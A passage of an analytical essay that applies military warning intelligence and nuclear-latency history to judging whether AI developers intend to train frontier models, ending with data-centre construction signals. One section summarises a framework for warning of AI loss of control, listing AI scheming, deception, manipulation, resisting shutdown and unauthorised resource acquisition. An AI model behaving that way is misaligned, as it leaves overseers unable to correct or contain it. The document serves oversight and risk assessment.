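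The same could be done for a company. Suppose an observer learns in May that a senior engineer has moved, in July that the company has applied for a power connection, and in September that it has leased a warehouse. Listed by date of report, these look like a steady build-up over the summer. If all three happened in January, they look like the results of one board meeting and should count as one piece of evidence instead of three, just as a start-up's hiring and chip leases after a funding round shouldn't count separately. That piece of evidence is more interesting, though, because it gives the observer a date on which somebody senior probably decided something, even if what they decided is still uncertain.

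Critics complained that chronologies made events look connected merely because they happened at the same time. Grabo replied that after a crisis, analysts nearly always find that more of the information was relevant than most people had thought. Her reply relies on crises that occurred, which weakens it. Puzzling reports also accumulate in months when no crisis follows, but analysts have much less reason to go back and study them.

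### Capability first, then intent

Under an old military rule, intelligence officers should estimate what an enemy can do, not what it intends to do. Grabo accepted the rule for a commander in the field but not for a government, which wants to know what is going to happen. Her example is the German high command in the spring of 1944, facing an enormous Allied army across the English Channel. It would have been ridiculous for the Germans to say that they could see the capability but couldn't judge the intent.

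She still insisted that analysts understand capability first. Governments have dismissed the chance of an attack partly because nobody told them plainly how large the opposing force had become. She argues that an extraordinary build-up is often the best single sign of intent, since states don't ordinarily pay for one without expecting to use it. Calling up half a million reservists takes workers out of the economy, so it is stronger evidence than propaganda, which costs little. Her reasoning comes from her experience as an analyst and matches the logic of costly signals.

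To weigh a step, Grabo asks how rare it is, and in particular how often it has happened in crises that didn't lead to war. This is close to asking for a likelihood ratio. By this test, steps such as sending prisoner-of-war interrogators to front-line units or stockpiling spare rails beside a railway that the enemy might bomb are strong evidence, because few governments would take them in peacetime. They also cost much less than moving an army.

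A large force on a border doesn't always mean war, however. The Soviet Union built up its forces along the Chinese border over several years, and in 1969 the two countries came close to a wider conflict but did not fight one. Grabo points out that this build-up lacked the hurry she had seen before real invasions. She also thought an attack would have been very risky and would not have solved Moscow's problem with China. These distinctions are sensible, but she does not count how many large build-ups ended in an attack and how many did not. Most of her cases are wars that happened, so her claim that the odds of attack are high is an experienced analyst's judgement rather than a measured rate.

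### Korea, 1950

China's entry into the Korean War is her main example of evidence that arrived in time but did no good. Soon after American and United Nations forces intervened in June 1950, reports described Chinese troops moving north. By late July it was clear that much of China's Fourth Field Army had left the south of the country.

American analysts then argued over what they could report. One group kept the official register of enemy units, known as the order of battle, and would not move a unit on the map until they had identified and located it. The warning analysts thought that dozens of imprecise reports of troop trains were enough to say that a large force was gathering in Manchuria, next to Korea. The first group could veto such statements, and they accepted most of the build-up only around 1 October. Grabo estimates that their criteria delayed the warning by at least six weeks.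 The Chinese force in Manchuria was probably at least twice the size of most estimates.

On 3 October, China told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it would enter the war if American and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line that divided North from South Korea. When those forces advanced and Chinese troops did not appear, many analysts concluded that it was too late for China to intervene usefully. In the week before the first contact with Chinese troops, around 26 October, the warning committee recorded a growing probability that China had decided against open intervention. The committee then revised its assessment and gave a substantial warning on 15 November. But nobody halted the advance towards the Chinese border, and on 26 November China launched a massive offensive.

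The case supports Grabo on the value of a build-up as evidence, but a build-up can still leave its purpose unclear. Some of the troops moving north might have been going to Fujian province for an assault on Taiwan, as many China specialists expected. A later study applied Bayes' rule to the evidence available in mid-November and put the odds of major intervention at 3 to 1, or 75%. Grabo thought the best-informed warning analysts might have said 5 to 1, or 83%, at the time. Both estimates date from after the event, when it is easier to see which reports mattered.

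The dispute over the register has a close parallel in AI. An analyst who counts only chips whose owner and location are confirmed will usually produce a figure that is too low and too late, while one who adds every rumoured order will sometimes count the same chips twice or include chips that are never delivered. Grabo wanted governments to hear from both kinds of analyst in a crisis and to give neither a veto. That seems right here too, provided each estimate comes with its standard of proof.

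### Czechoslovakia, 1968

In the spring of 1968 the Soviet Union was trying to bring Czechoslovakia's reforming government back into line. On 7 and 8 May it sent newly mobilised units to the Czechoslovak border and kept some of them ready there for more than three months. One regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May and then had to return it. The invasion did not come until the night of 20 August, although issuing ammunition looks like one of the last things an army does before it attacks.

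The build-up grew much larger in late July. Moscow called part of it an exercise, but took trucks and drivers from civilian work at the height of the harvest, when farms most needed them. The number of Soviet divisions in Poland rose from the usual two to eleven or twelve by early August. Grabo found the movement of supplies even more persuasive than the divisions, because she saw no conceivable need for it except an invasion.

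American intelligence judged that Soviet forces were ready to invade Czechoslovakia on about 1 August. When they didn't, and the two countries' leaders reached a shaky political agreement, analysts relaxed and gave the threat less weight in their reports, even though supplies kept moving and Soviet capability kept growing. Grabo concludes that analysts can often judge whether an attack is coming but rarely when. She cites a study of 162 planned attacks, of which 44% began late, 5% early and 51% on schedule. Large training runs and data centres also fall behind schedule, so a missed date is poor evidence that a developer has changed its mind.

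Many analysts had interpreted the Soviet build-up as pressure on the Czechoslovak government. Grabo answers that applying pressure does not require a force designed to overcome armed resistance. This goes a little too far, since a threat is more convincing when the force behind it could win. She is more persuasive when she says that a state may be determined to attack unless it gets what it wants some other way. The build-up was good evidence of that conditional intention. A developer that plans to scale only if a pilot succeeds also has a conditional intention.

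After the invasion, some of the analysts it had surprised most made the opposite mistake and feared that the Soviet Union would invade Romania, although there was almost no sign of a troop build-up on the Romanian border.

### What leaders and intelligence services notice

The Romanian scare suggests that evidence alone doesn't determine what observers believe. In a 2013 study, Yarhi-Milo examined which evidence observers used to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. Her three cases were British judgements of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American judgements of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and during Ronald Reagan's second term. She read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

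One theory is that observers judge a state's intentions by actions that require real sacrifice, such as pulling out of a foreign war. Another is that they look at military strength and how it changes. Yarhi-Milo proposed a third, called selective attention. According to this theory, political leaders give special weight to vivid information, above all their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, even though those leaders can be friendly without giving anything up. They also interpret new evidence through their existing beliefs, so a leader who expects the worst may dismiss a major concession as a trick. Intelligence services rely instead on weapons inventories, because they are organised to collect and count that information.

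Her cases fitted selective attention better than either rival theory. She didn't ask whether leaders or intelligence services were more often right, so the study gives no reason to trust one over the other. But it does suggest that two honest observers can reach different conclusions about the same developer for reasons that have little to do with the developer. A minister who has had dinner with a company's founder may come away certain that the founder's ambition is real or that it is only talk. A research group that tracks chips will probably describe intent in terms of chips, and may therefore overestimate the intent to scale of a company such as Meta, which uses many of its chips to select advertisements.

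### Waiting for unambiguous warning

Waiting until the evidence is beyond dispute can spare policymakers some of these disagreements, but Copple (2024) argues in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a US Army War College article, that this is a dangerous way to plan. She describes a meeting at which American officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define unambiguous warning, the clear final sign that a war is about to start, and ended up further apart than when they began.

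Israel's experience in 1973 is her main case. Its planners counted on 48 hours of unambiguous warning before an Egyptian attack, enough time to mobilise. They also had an informal checklist, known as the Concept, according to which Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counterattack. The checklist was a reasonable summary of how Egypt used to fight, and because of it Israeli intelligence watched Egyptian airfields. But Egypt had concluded that it would lose too many aircraft in an opening air strike, and planned to send ground troops across the Suez Canal instead.

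A lack of evidence can also mislead. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, Japan's aircraft carriers stopped using their radios. An American naval intelligence officer assumed from the silence that they were still in home waters, but they were sailing towards Hawaii.

Warning sometimes works. American and British intelligence warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, and field hospitals near the border were a strong late sign. France and Germany were still surprised because they didn't believe Vladimir Putin was serious. Copple concludes that governments should make plans they can start carrying out on ambiguous warning, based on an adversary's posture and readiness.

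A regulator watching AI developers can likewise match its response to the strength of the evidence. Asking a company about its plans is reasonable when there is a 10% chance that it intends to scale, since a false alarm wastes little more than a meeting. A government considering sabotage would need far better evidence, and might not get it before the model is finished.

### The method applied to AI systems

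In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a version of the method for AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, want to warn of a situation in which an AI system strays so far from its authorised limits that its operators can't prevent, contain or reverse the results. They keep the distinction between indicators and indications and propose seven indicators:

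- scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing to behave
- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal competently in situations unlike those in training
- drifting gradually away from intended behaviour.

They also define warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the indications come only from research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in products people are using, and level 3 requires a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, signs that systems are concealing their behaviour, and measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control have fundamentally failed.

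All seven indicators describe the behaviour of an existing model, not what its developer plans to do next. A company could raise billions for a frontier run without setting off any of them, and a university could set one off by finding deception in a small model it has no wish to enlarge. A government might learn from the framework that a developer's current model is dangerous, but the framework would be of little help in finding the next developer.

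Grabo drew her best indicators from crises that had ended in war. There has been no full loss of control to learn from in the same way, but observers of developers can study the several companies that have already gone from a first cluster to a frontier model.

According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research and products in use. Another sighting of deception is therefore weak evidence by itself, so the levels depend on how often the indicators appear and how many appear together.

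### When heavy spending is normal

Most armies are at peace most of the time, which helps warning analysts. Real preparations for war include things that armies rarely or never do in peacetime, so they stand out. Grabo guesses that things are normal about 95% of the time, so an analyst with no information could report that nothing unusual was happening and nearly always be right.

That advantage disappears if what counts as normal changes. From the late 1960s, Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal so that Israeli analysts would get used to seeing troops there. About a week before the war of October 1973, Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for that year's exercise, and then that 20,000 reservists had gone home. According to Copple, Israeli commanders did not realise until 5 October that this was not an exercise, and Egypt attacked the next day.

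Egypt had to work for years to make its preparations look routine. An AI boom makes developers' preparations look routine without anyone trying to deceive. In the invented example of 200 organisations, only 5% of those with no intent to scale bought a large cluster. If a boom raises that figure to 35%, the likelihood ratio drops from 14 to 2, and the chance that a buyer intends to scale drops from 42% to about 10%, even though the purchase is as large and expensive as before. Grabo found urgency in most real preparations for war, but urgency doesn't help much as a sign of intent when every company is rushing to get chips and electricity.

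An indicator list for AI developers needs frequent revision as spending rises and falls. It also helps to compare a company with similar companies and with its own past, because a computing cluster that is ordinary for a cloud provider would be unusual for a law firm.

Grabo describes a kind of evidence that may be more informative during a boom. Shortly before a war, armies usually stop their routine training and call troops back to base, so a report that things look quiet can mean an alert has begun. A developer's equivalent would be to stop something it normally does, such as renting chips to profitable customers or keeping its best engineers on a successful product. These choices are sacrifices however much everyone else is spending.

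A quiet period can mean that preparations are nearly complete. The most visible military preparations, large movements of troops and supplies, often begin weeks or months before an attack. The last steps, such as staff conferences and final orders, are much harder to see. Similarly, once a developer has filled its data centre with chips, it can start a training run without doing anything that outsiders would notice, and the run may last for months. An observer who sees no new purchases in that time may wrongly conclude that the developer has lost interest.

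## What nuclear latency shows about capability and intent

Grabo's cases don't show how often armies prepare for war and then don't fight. The history of nuclear weapons is more useful here, because scholars have listed the countries that gained the means to make a bomb, including those that never made one. Historians have also read many of the secret forecasts that governments wrote about each other at the time.

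Basic bomb designs are in published literature, so the hard part of building a bomb is getting the material. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, to 3–5% for most power reactors and preferably to more than 90% for a bomb. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel for use in new fuel or a weapon. A government that opens either kind of plant can therefore say it wants electricity, and outsiders can't disprove this by looking at the plant alone.

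### How often the means led to a bomb

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries developed nuclear latency, the capacity to build nuclear weapons, between 1939 and 2012. Only 10 of them, about a third, went on to acquire an arsenal.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio from real cases. Ten of the world's roughly 195 countries have built nuclear weapons, a base rate of about 5%. All ten had an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and so did 21 of the other 185, or 11%. Plants were about nine times as common among countries that built a bomb as among those that didn't, so learning that a country has one raises the probability that it built a bomb from 5% to 32%. Learning that it has none is even more informative, because a country without a plant can't make its own bomb material.

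However, a country needs only one small experimental plant to be on the list. Iraq and Libya are both on it, and neither managed to build a bomb. A list of countries that had mastered the technology would be shorter, and a larger share of them would probably have built weapons.

A country that never built a bomb may still have wanted one. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 latent countries. Ten built weapons, 17 others had a weapons programme at some point, and five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never did. The 27 countries with a programme make up 84% of the total, but this share can overstate how well a plant indicates intent, because a programme may have ended long before the plant was built. Japan's military worked on a bomb during the Second World War and gave up by the end of it, decades before Japan had a civilian enrichment industry.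 An observer who took the new plants as a sign that Japan wanted weapons would have been wrong, even though Japan is one of the 27.

Whitlark and Mehta also found that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity predicted latency, while a country's energy needs generally did not. Governments that say their plant is only for electricity are therefore often leaving out other reasons, although the five exceptions show that some are sincere.

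### The danger zone

The Nuclear Fuel Cycle Index, published in 2020, is meant to measure how far a country's nuclear programme has advanced, not only whether it has a plant. It scores each country from 0 to 10 on eight parts of the programme, ranging from uranium mining to power reactors. Enrichment and reprocessing can each add up to 2 points, and the other six parts up to 1 each. A plant adds more points if it is larger or has run for longer. For example, a new laboratory-scale enrichment plant adds 0.4 points, a pilot plant that has run for ten years adds 1.4, and a commercial plant of the same age adds 2.

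| Country and year | Score | Situation in that year |
|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2007 | 0.8 | Israel bombed a reactor under construction |
| Libya, 2003 | 2.4 | Agreed to give up its weapons programme |
| Iraq, 1991 | 3.4 | The Gulf War ended its weapons programme |
| South Africa, 1982 | 4.4 | Had two assembled bombs |
| North Korea, 2006 | 5.5 | First nuclear test |
| Israel, 1979 | 5.7 | Suspected test over the ocean |
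| India, 1974 | 6.5 | First nuclear test |
| Pakistan, 1990 | 6.5 | US president stopped certifying that it had no bomb |
| Brazil, 1998 | 6.6 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Argentina, 1995 | 7.2 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

All five countries that got the bomb in this period did so with scores between 4.4 and 6.5, the index's "danger zone". Countries with lower scores lacked the means, and those that have passed through the zone without building a bomb rarely build one later.

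There are good reasons to expect this pattern. A medium-sized programme is too small to fuel a power industry, so it is harder to justify on civilian grounds than a large one. A country with a large programme has already passed up many chances to build a bomb, and it has more to lose. Miller, a political scientist who studies proliferation, argues that nuclear energy programmes add to a state's technical capacity but also make a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly.

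The danger zone is a weak measure, though. The sample is 14 hand-picked countries. The zone's edges are the lowest and highest scores among the countries that got the bomb, so it was bound to contain all of them. Brazil falls outside it by a tenth of a point. The scores also depend on the chosen year, and the right year is debatable. Pakistan scores 6.5 in 1990 but 7.8 in 1998, when it first tested openly. Above all, nobody has counted how many countries have passed through the zone without building a bomb. Argentina and Brazil almost certainly did, and South Korea was still in it in 2019. Without that count, the index can't give the probability that a country in the zone will build weapons.

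The claim about countries beyond the zone is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the exact scores. If a country could have built a bomb in any of the last twenty years and hasn't, each year adds a little evidence that it doesn't want one. But that evidence could quickly lose its value if, say, the country lost the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, a book chapter, attributes weak predictions to political scientists who often ignore the technology and technical writers who often ignore the politics.

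### How a treaty changed the meaning of a plant

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, changed what the same plant implied about intent. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026) points out that Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all enrich uranium today. None is thought to be seeking a bomb.

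Müller and Schmidt (2010) found that 24 of 58 economically capable states (41%) engaged in nuclear weapons activity before the treaty opened, compared with 13 of 83 (16%) afterwards. If enrichment plants were three times as common among states engaged in weapons activity as among other states (an invented ratio), finding a plant would have raised the probability of weapons activity from 41% to 68% before the treaty, but from 16% to only 36% after it.

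The treaty probably isn't responsible for the whole fall, because the United States and the Soviet Union also put heavy pressure on their allies. South Korea, for example, signed the treaty in 1968 but ran a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, which it abandoned because of American pressure. It ratified the treaty in 1975.

The treaty also changed how strongly secrecy and openness indicate intent. An honest state can now enrich uranium openly, so it has less reason to hide a plant, and a hidden one is more suspicious than it would have been in 1960. But a government that wants a bomb has to disguise its programme as a civilian one, so openness isn't much reassurance.

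Refusing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a clue to a country's intent. Bollfrass (2021), in *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, compared American, British and West German intelligence assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. Both countries rejected the treaty and resisted inspections, and analysts rightly paid them more attention for it. India went on to build weapons. Argentina, in Bollfrass's view, refused mostly out of nationalism and probably never intended to build any. Refusal was therefore a good reason to watch a country, but it had a mixed record as a predictor of whether that country would build weapons.

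Promises misled analysts too. American, British and German intelligence all assumed that India would not use material from foreign-supplied facilities for an explosion. India had openly argued that an underground "peaceful" explosion would break neither its supply agreements nor the test ban treaty of 1963. In 1974 it set off such an explosion with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The analysts had relied on their own interpretation of the agreements rather than India's.

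### Hedging

Some governments want a nuclear programme that falls between a purely civilian one and a bomb. Ariel Levite, an Israeli nuclear policy expert, described nuclear hedging in the early 2000s as a national strategy of keeping, or appearing to keep, a workable option to acquire weapons within weeks to a few years. The American political scientist Vipin Narang later divided hedgers into several kinds. Technical hedgers develop the means to build weapons without any active interest in having them. Insurance hedgers intend to build weapons if something specific goes wrong, such as an ally abandoning them. Hard hedgers come close to a bomb and stop, often because their leaders can't agree on whether to finish it.

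Hedging can benefit a state greatly even if it never builds a bomb. Whitlark and Mehta cite West Germany, which used its latent capacity to bargain hard with the United States over giving up nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that latent states are less likely to become targets in military disputes. Whitlark and Mehta think their own research suggests that this protection is overstated, but a government that believes in it still has a reason to hedge. Hedging may also be less risky than a weapons programme. Iran kept its enrichment technology under the 2015 nuclear deal, while Iraq and Syria had their facilities bombed.

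A hedging state is hard to classify because its intention to build a bomb may be conditional. Bollfrass describes India's policy in the mid-1960s as keeping open the possibility of developing a weapons option later. In 1972, Canadian officials thought India was still leaving its options open, and they were probably right until about that spring.

A hedging state may also want rivals to see its plants, because a threat to go nuclear works only if they believe it. Visible preparations could therefore reflect real intent, a conditional plan or a bluff. The amount of bomb material a state makes can also mislead. Laderman, Gough and colleagues (2026), in *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes*, point out that the United States made more than its defence plans required, and that China's arsenal stayed small relative to its stockpile of material. They warn against inferring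 how many weapons a state intends to have from how much material it makes, and advise analysts to keep declared intent, inferred capability and technical possibility separate.

### Iraq in 2002

In the *Key Judgments* of an October 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. But Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme, and inspectors had dismantled its facilities after the 1991 Gulf War.

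The agencies relied on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, magnets, high-speed balancing machines and machine tools. The tubes could serve as rotors in centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Most agencies called all this "compelling evidence", according to the Parliament of Australia's *A Comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*. A presidential inquiry, the WMD Commission, later called the agencies' work on Iraq "a major intelligence failure". Its 2005 report found that the nuclear judgement had rested mainly on the tubes, and that most agencies had been wrong about their purpose, which was to make conventional weapons.

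Some officials judged the tubes correctly. In a dissent reproduced by Carnegie, an American think tank, the State Department's intelligence bureau noted that Iraq was buying very large quantities, testing the tubes in ways that didn't suit centrifuges, and making unusually little effort at secrecy. The last point is a good one, because if hiding a purchase is evidence of a weapons programme, failing to hide it must be evidence against one.

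The Energy Department, whose experts knew the most about centrifuges, also thought that the tubes were probably for conventional weapons. That removed its best piece of evidence for a nuclear programme, yet its Office of Intelligence still judged in *Iraq* (2002) that the other indicators "collectively" showed an intention to revive the programme. This repeats the error of multiplying the indicators' likelihood ratios as if they were independent. Magnets and machine tools have plenty of ordinary uses, and a state rebuilding its conventional arms industry will probably want several such things at once.

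The agencies had also explained away gaps in the evidence, judging that Iraq's skill at deception let them see only a portion of its weapons work. This was understandable, since inspectors had discovered extensive concealment after 1991. But if seeing a purchase counts as evidence of a programme, and seeing nothing counts as evidence of a well-hidden one, no observation could have lowered the estimate. According to Bollfrass, Iraq also deliberately kept others uncertain to deter Iran.

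### India from 1972 to 1974

The mistake about India was the opposite one. On 26 July 1972 the US Embassy in India (1972) reported that India could build a simple nuclear device within months of deciding to, but that there was no evidence it had decided to test one. A week later the whole intelligence community estimated the chance of a test in the next several years as "roughly even". India exploded a device on 18 May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful.

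The declassified files in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) show that Indian scientists began concentrated work on the components in the spring of 1972, and that the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved final preparations that September. The embassy's cable may therefore have been literally correct, because in July India had perhaps not yet made a formal decision. But looking for the moment of decision was a poor way to follow a project that was already under way. India's public position was a better guide. Its spokesmen kept repeating that it was studying peaceful nuclear explosions, as the embassy reported in a later dispatch, *India's Nuclear Intentions*.

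The Americans had other clues. In June 1972 a Japanese diplomat told them that India had decided to test, and named the right desert. They discounted this because it was not his ministry's official view. In April 1973 John Pinajian, an American scientist posted to India, became suspicious when he couldn't get access to key people and laboratories. When he got in a month later, he noticed that the staff responsible for experiments were missing. Grabo would have valued this clue because it concerns people who have stopped doing their normal work. In January 1974, four months before the test, the embassy nonetheless judged an early test less likely than in previous years because India had economic problems.

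An official post-mortem concluded that the evidence in the 1972 estimate supported 60–40 odds in favour of a test, rather than the "roughly even" odds it gave. That ten-point change would probably have made little difference. The agencies made worse mistakes afterwards. They produced less and less analysis of India over the following 20 months, and everyone assumed that somebody else was looking for evidence of its intentions. Nobody asked the photographic analysts to examine satellite pictures that the agencies had specifically requested. The agencies had also concentrated on capabilities more than intentions, although they had known for years that India had the capability.

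After India's test, analysts overcorrected. In August 1974 they thought India would probably launch a secret programme to make a few weapons, but India made no basic decision to build weapons until the 1980s. It had wanted a nuclear explosion but did not yet want an arsenal, and analysts who treated these as one intention were wrong both before and after the test.

### How good the forecasts were overall

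The assessments of Iraq and India are famous because they were wrong. Miller (2021) reviewed a more ordinary record of close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966, and found that almost 80% of the testable ones were correct. In his *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, predictions that a country would pursue weapons were right 44% of the time in 1957–58 and 84% of the time in 1960–66. When analysts expressed certainty, they were right in 6 of 14 cases in the early years and 29 of 31 in the later years.

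Many of the early errors were about industrial countries such as Canada, Sweden, Japan and West Germany, which analysts wrongly believed intended to build weapons. All of them had the means to do so or could soon get them, so analysts may have inferred intent from capability. Miller credits the improvement to learning from these failures. He doubts that better satellites were responsible, because photographs of a dual-use plant reveal little about its purpose. His results exclude about a fifth of the assessments because they were too vague to mark right or wrong.

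Bollfrass reported similar conclusions from a wider set of countries on Good Authority, a politics website. American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90% of the time, though that figure includes judgements of capability, which are easier. Since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates, so the error about India is more typical than the one about Iraq. Larger programmes were harder to assess. Assessments were better where inspections were stricter, even if inspectors only checked the accounts of declared sites, because their presence makes it harder to hide other work.

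In his study of India and Argentina, analysts who knew more about a country's facilities described them better, but more information about its intentions did not reliably give them a more accurate view of what it would do. West Germany's close commercial ties to Argentina's nuclear industry gave its analysts good insight into what Argentina could build, yet they still avoided predicting whether it would build a bomb. Two countries are too few to settle the matter, but an observer of AI developers shouldn't assume that a better estimate of a company's chips will bring a better estimate of its plans.

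### Steps that pointed more directly to weapons

An enrichment plant has an obvious civilian use, but some other steps, most clearly work on the bomb itself, have few innocent explanations. South Africa built a test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977, before it had enough enriched uranium for a weapon, and had a working bomb by 1979. Indian scientists' work on explosive components also led to a test within about two years. But Iran worked on weapons and then stopped in 2003, according to a 2007 US estimate, and had no bomb in 2019 despite having mastered the uranium fuel cycle. Weapons work is therefore good evidence that a government is interested in a bomb, but weaker evidence that it will finish one. It is also small in scale and easy to hide. India's took place inside a research centre that Americans visited.

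Several secret nuclear facilities, including the Syrian reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, belonged to states that wanted weapons or had wanted them. Argentina is the exception. In 1978 it started a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and only about a dozen people knew of the entire project. The government announced it in 1983. Many scholars take the secrecy as proof that Argentina wanted weapons, but Bollfrass points out that the plant's layout was poorly suited to making bomb-grade uranium, and thinks the fuel was probably for naval propulsion. He attributes the secrecy to Argentina's reaction against American efforts to restrict its nuclear trade.

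A uranium enrichment plant is suspicious when a country has no reactors that need its fuel, because the plant costs a great deal and saves nothing. South Africa made bomb-grade uranium before it had a single power reactor. Argentina also built an enrichment plant, in secret, although its power reactors ran on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment. In the early 1980s it even tried to make plutonium metal, the form a bomb requires. Yet Argentina probably had no plan to build a weapon. Some people in its government did want the option, which may explain these signs. Historians still disagree about the case four decades later, even with access to many of the files.

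### Where the comparison with AI fails

To produce a bomb, a nuclear programme must at some point take steps that generating electricity doesn't require, such as enriching uranium to 90% or building a test site. A frontier AI model, by contrast, runs on the same kinds of chips as a smaller one, the same engineers can build both, and the company sells both to the same customers for the same tasks. The two differ mostly in scale, so an observer has little to look for that corresponds to work on a warhead. This makes intent harder to judge for AI developers than it was for India, where the most telling steps existed but analysts missed them.

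AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA to count chips or check what data centres are running, and no treaty separates permitted training from forbidden training. Observers therefore lack the inspections that improved nuclear assessments, and they can't look for clues in a refusal to sign a treaty. A secret data centre is also weaker evidence of intent than a secret enrichment plant, because a company breaks no promise by hiding one and may only want to keep its plans from competitors.

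Motives differ even more. Few governments have had a strong reason to want nuclear weapons, and a successful civilian industry gives them a reason to abstain, since their foreign suppliers would cut them off if they sought weapons. In AI, commercial success pays for the next, larger model, and competitors' progress gives developers a reason to train it. AI probably has no counterpart to the reassuring end of the danger zone, because a technology company that has owned an enormous number of chips for years without training a frontier model can still use them to train one whenever its plans change.

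Latency also lasts longer in the nuclear case. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly what a bomb takes, and that amount doesn't rise from year to year. Japan can keep its nuclear option for decades by running the plants it has. The computing power needed to train a frontier AI model keeps rising, so a cluster that is large enough today soon won't be, and a developer that wants to keep the option has to go on buying or renting more chips. If no other part of its business can use them, several years of such spending would be much better evidence of intent than the first order.

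## Chip purchases and data centres

A developer that keeps buying chips also has to pay for buildings to house them, or pay someone else to house them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. Servers and networking make up $26 billion of that, and land, buildings and utility works make up the other $12 billion. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site costs $3.8 billion.

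A data centre's builder, which may not be the developer that trains models there, spends this money in stages over several years. The builder's loss from stopping may grow from a few thousand dollars early on to a billion late in the project.

### From announcement to operation

For a 100-megawatt site, the stages look roughly like this:

| Stage | What an outsider can see | What the builder loses by stopping |
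|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Press release | Almost nothing |
| Land | Property records, sometimes in a subsidiary's name | Legal fees and perhaps a deposit, since it can resell the land |
| Request for power | Public filings in some places | Study fees, at least $100,000 in Texas |
| Permits | Applications with blueprints and lists of generators | Engineering and legal fees |
| Orders for transformers, turbines and switchgear | Very little | Deposits, often 10–15% for on-site power systems |
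| Foundations, steel, roof, cooling | Satellite images | Up to $1.2 billion by completion |
| Chips | Leaks, company statements, sales estimates | Up to $2.6 billion, less whatever the chips fetch |
| Operation | Moving fans, water vapour, parked cars | Income from a working site |

The builder has risked little until it orders equipment. Money spent on construction is probably the hardest to recover, because a half-finished data hall is of little use except to another data centre company. Chips cost twice as much as construction, but in a shortage the owner can lease or sell them. Pouring foundations may therefore show more commitment than taking delivery of chips.

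Many requests for power are for projects that exist only on paper. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, over 87% of it for data centres, although demand on the whole Texas grid has never exceeded about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, classify 311 gigawatts as phantom demand. Speculative filings slowed after a new state law required a study fee and proof that the applicant controlled the site. A $100,000 fee is negligible for a company about to spend billions, but it adds up for someone filing speculative requests for many sites.

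Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as past its riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably three, of the following: land, a definite source of power, and approved permits. Land alone is weak evidence, because large companies buy it in several places and quietly abandon some of the sites. More than four years can pass between buying the land and finishing the data centre. Equipment orders are better evidence because several manufacturers have no free capacity for three or four years, so a builder that gives up its place in the queue loses time as well as its deposit.

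Permits often contain more detail than announcements. Data centres need air-quality permits for their backup diesel generators, and the number and size of these generators roughly indicate the site's peak power. Builders sometimes exceed their permits, though. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 there in April 2025. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

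Satellites can follow construction once it starts. Free, low-resolution pictures show the ground being cleared and buildings going up. High-resolution pictures show whether a building is a data hall, with rows of generators, large cooling units and an electrical substation, or a warehouse, with loading bays for lorries. Pictures taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of computer racks will stand.

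### How far to believe an announcement

In February 2026 the data company Sightline Climate counted 140 large data centres due to open worldwide that year, with at least 16 gigawatts of capacity. According to Latitude Media (2026), only 5 gigawatts were under construction, and a quarter of the projects had not disclosed where they would get their power. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives the typical building time as 12 to 18 months, so a project that had not broken ground by February would have needed unusually fast construction to open by December. Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the year's large data centres to be late, compared with 26% of 110 projects in 2025.

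By April, news outlets had turned this forecast into a headline claim that half of the year's American data centres would be delayed or cancelled. Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that Sightline probably tracked mainly large, publicly announced projects, including many speculative ones from inexperienced builders. By their own satellite analysis, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Their forecast of the capacity that cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months.

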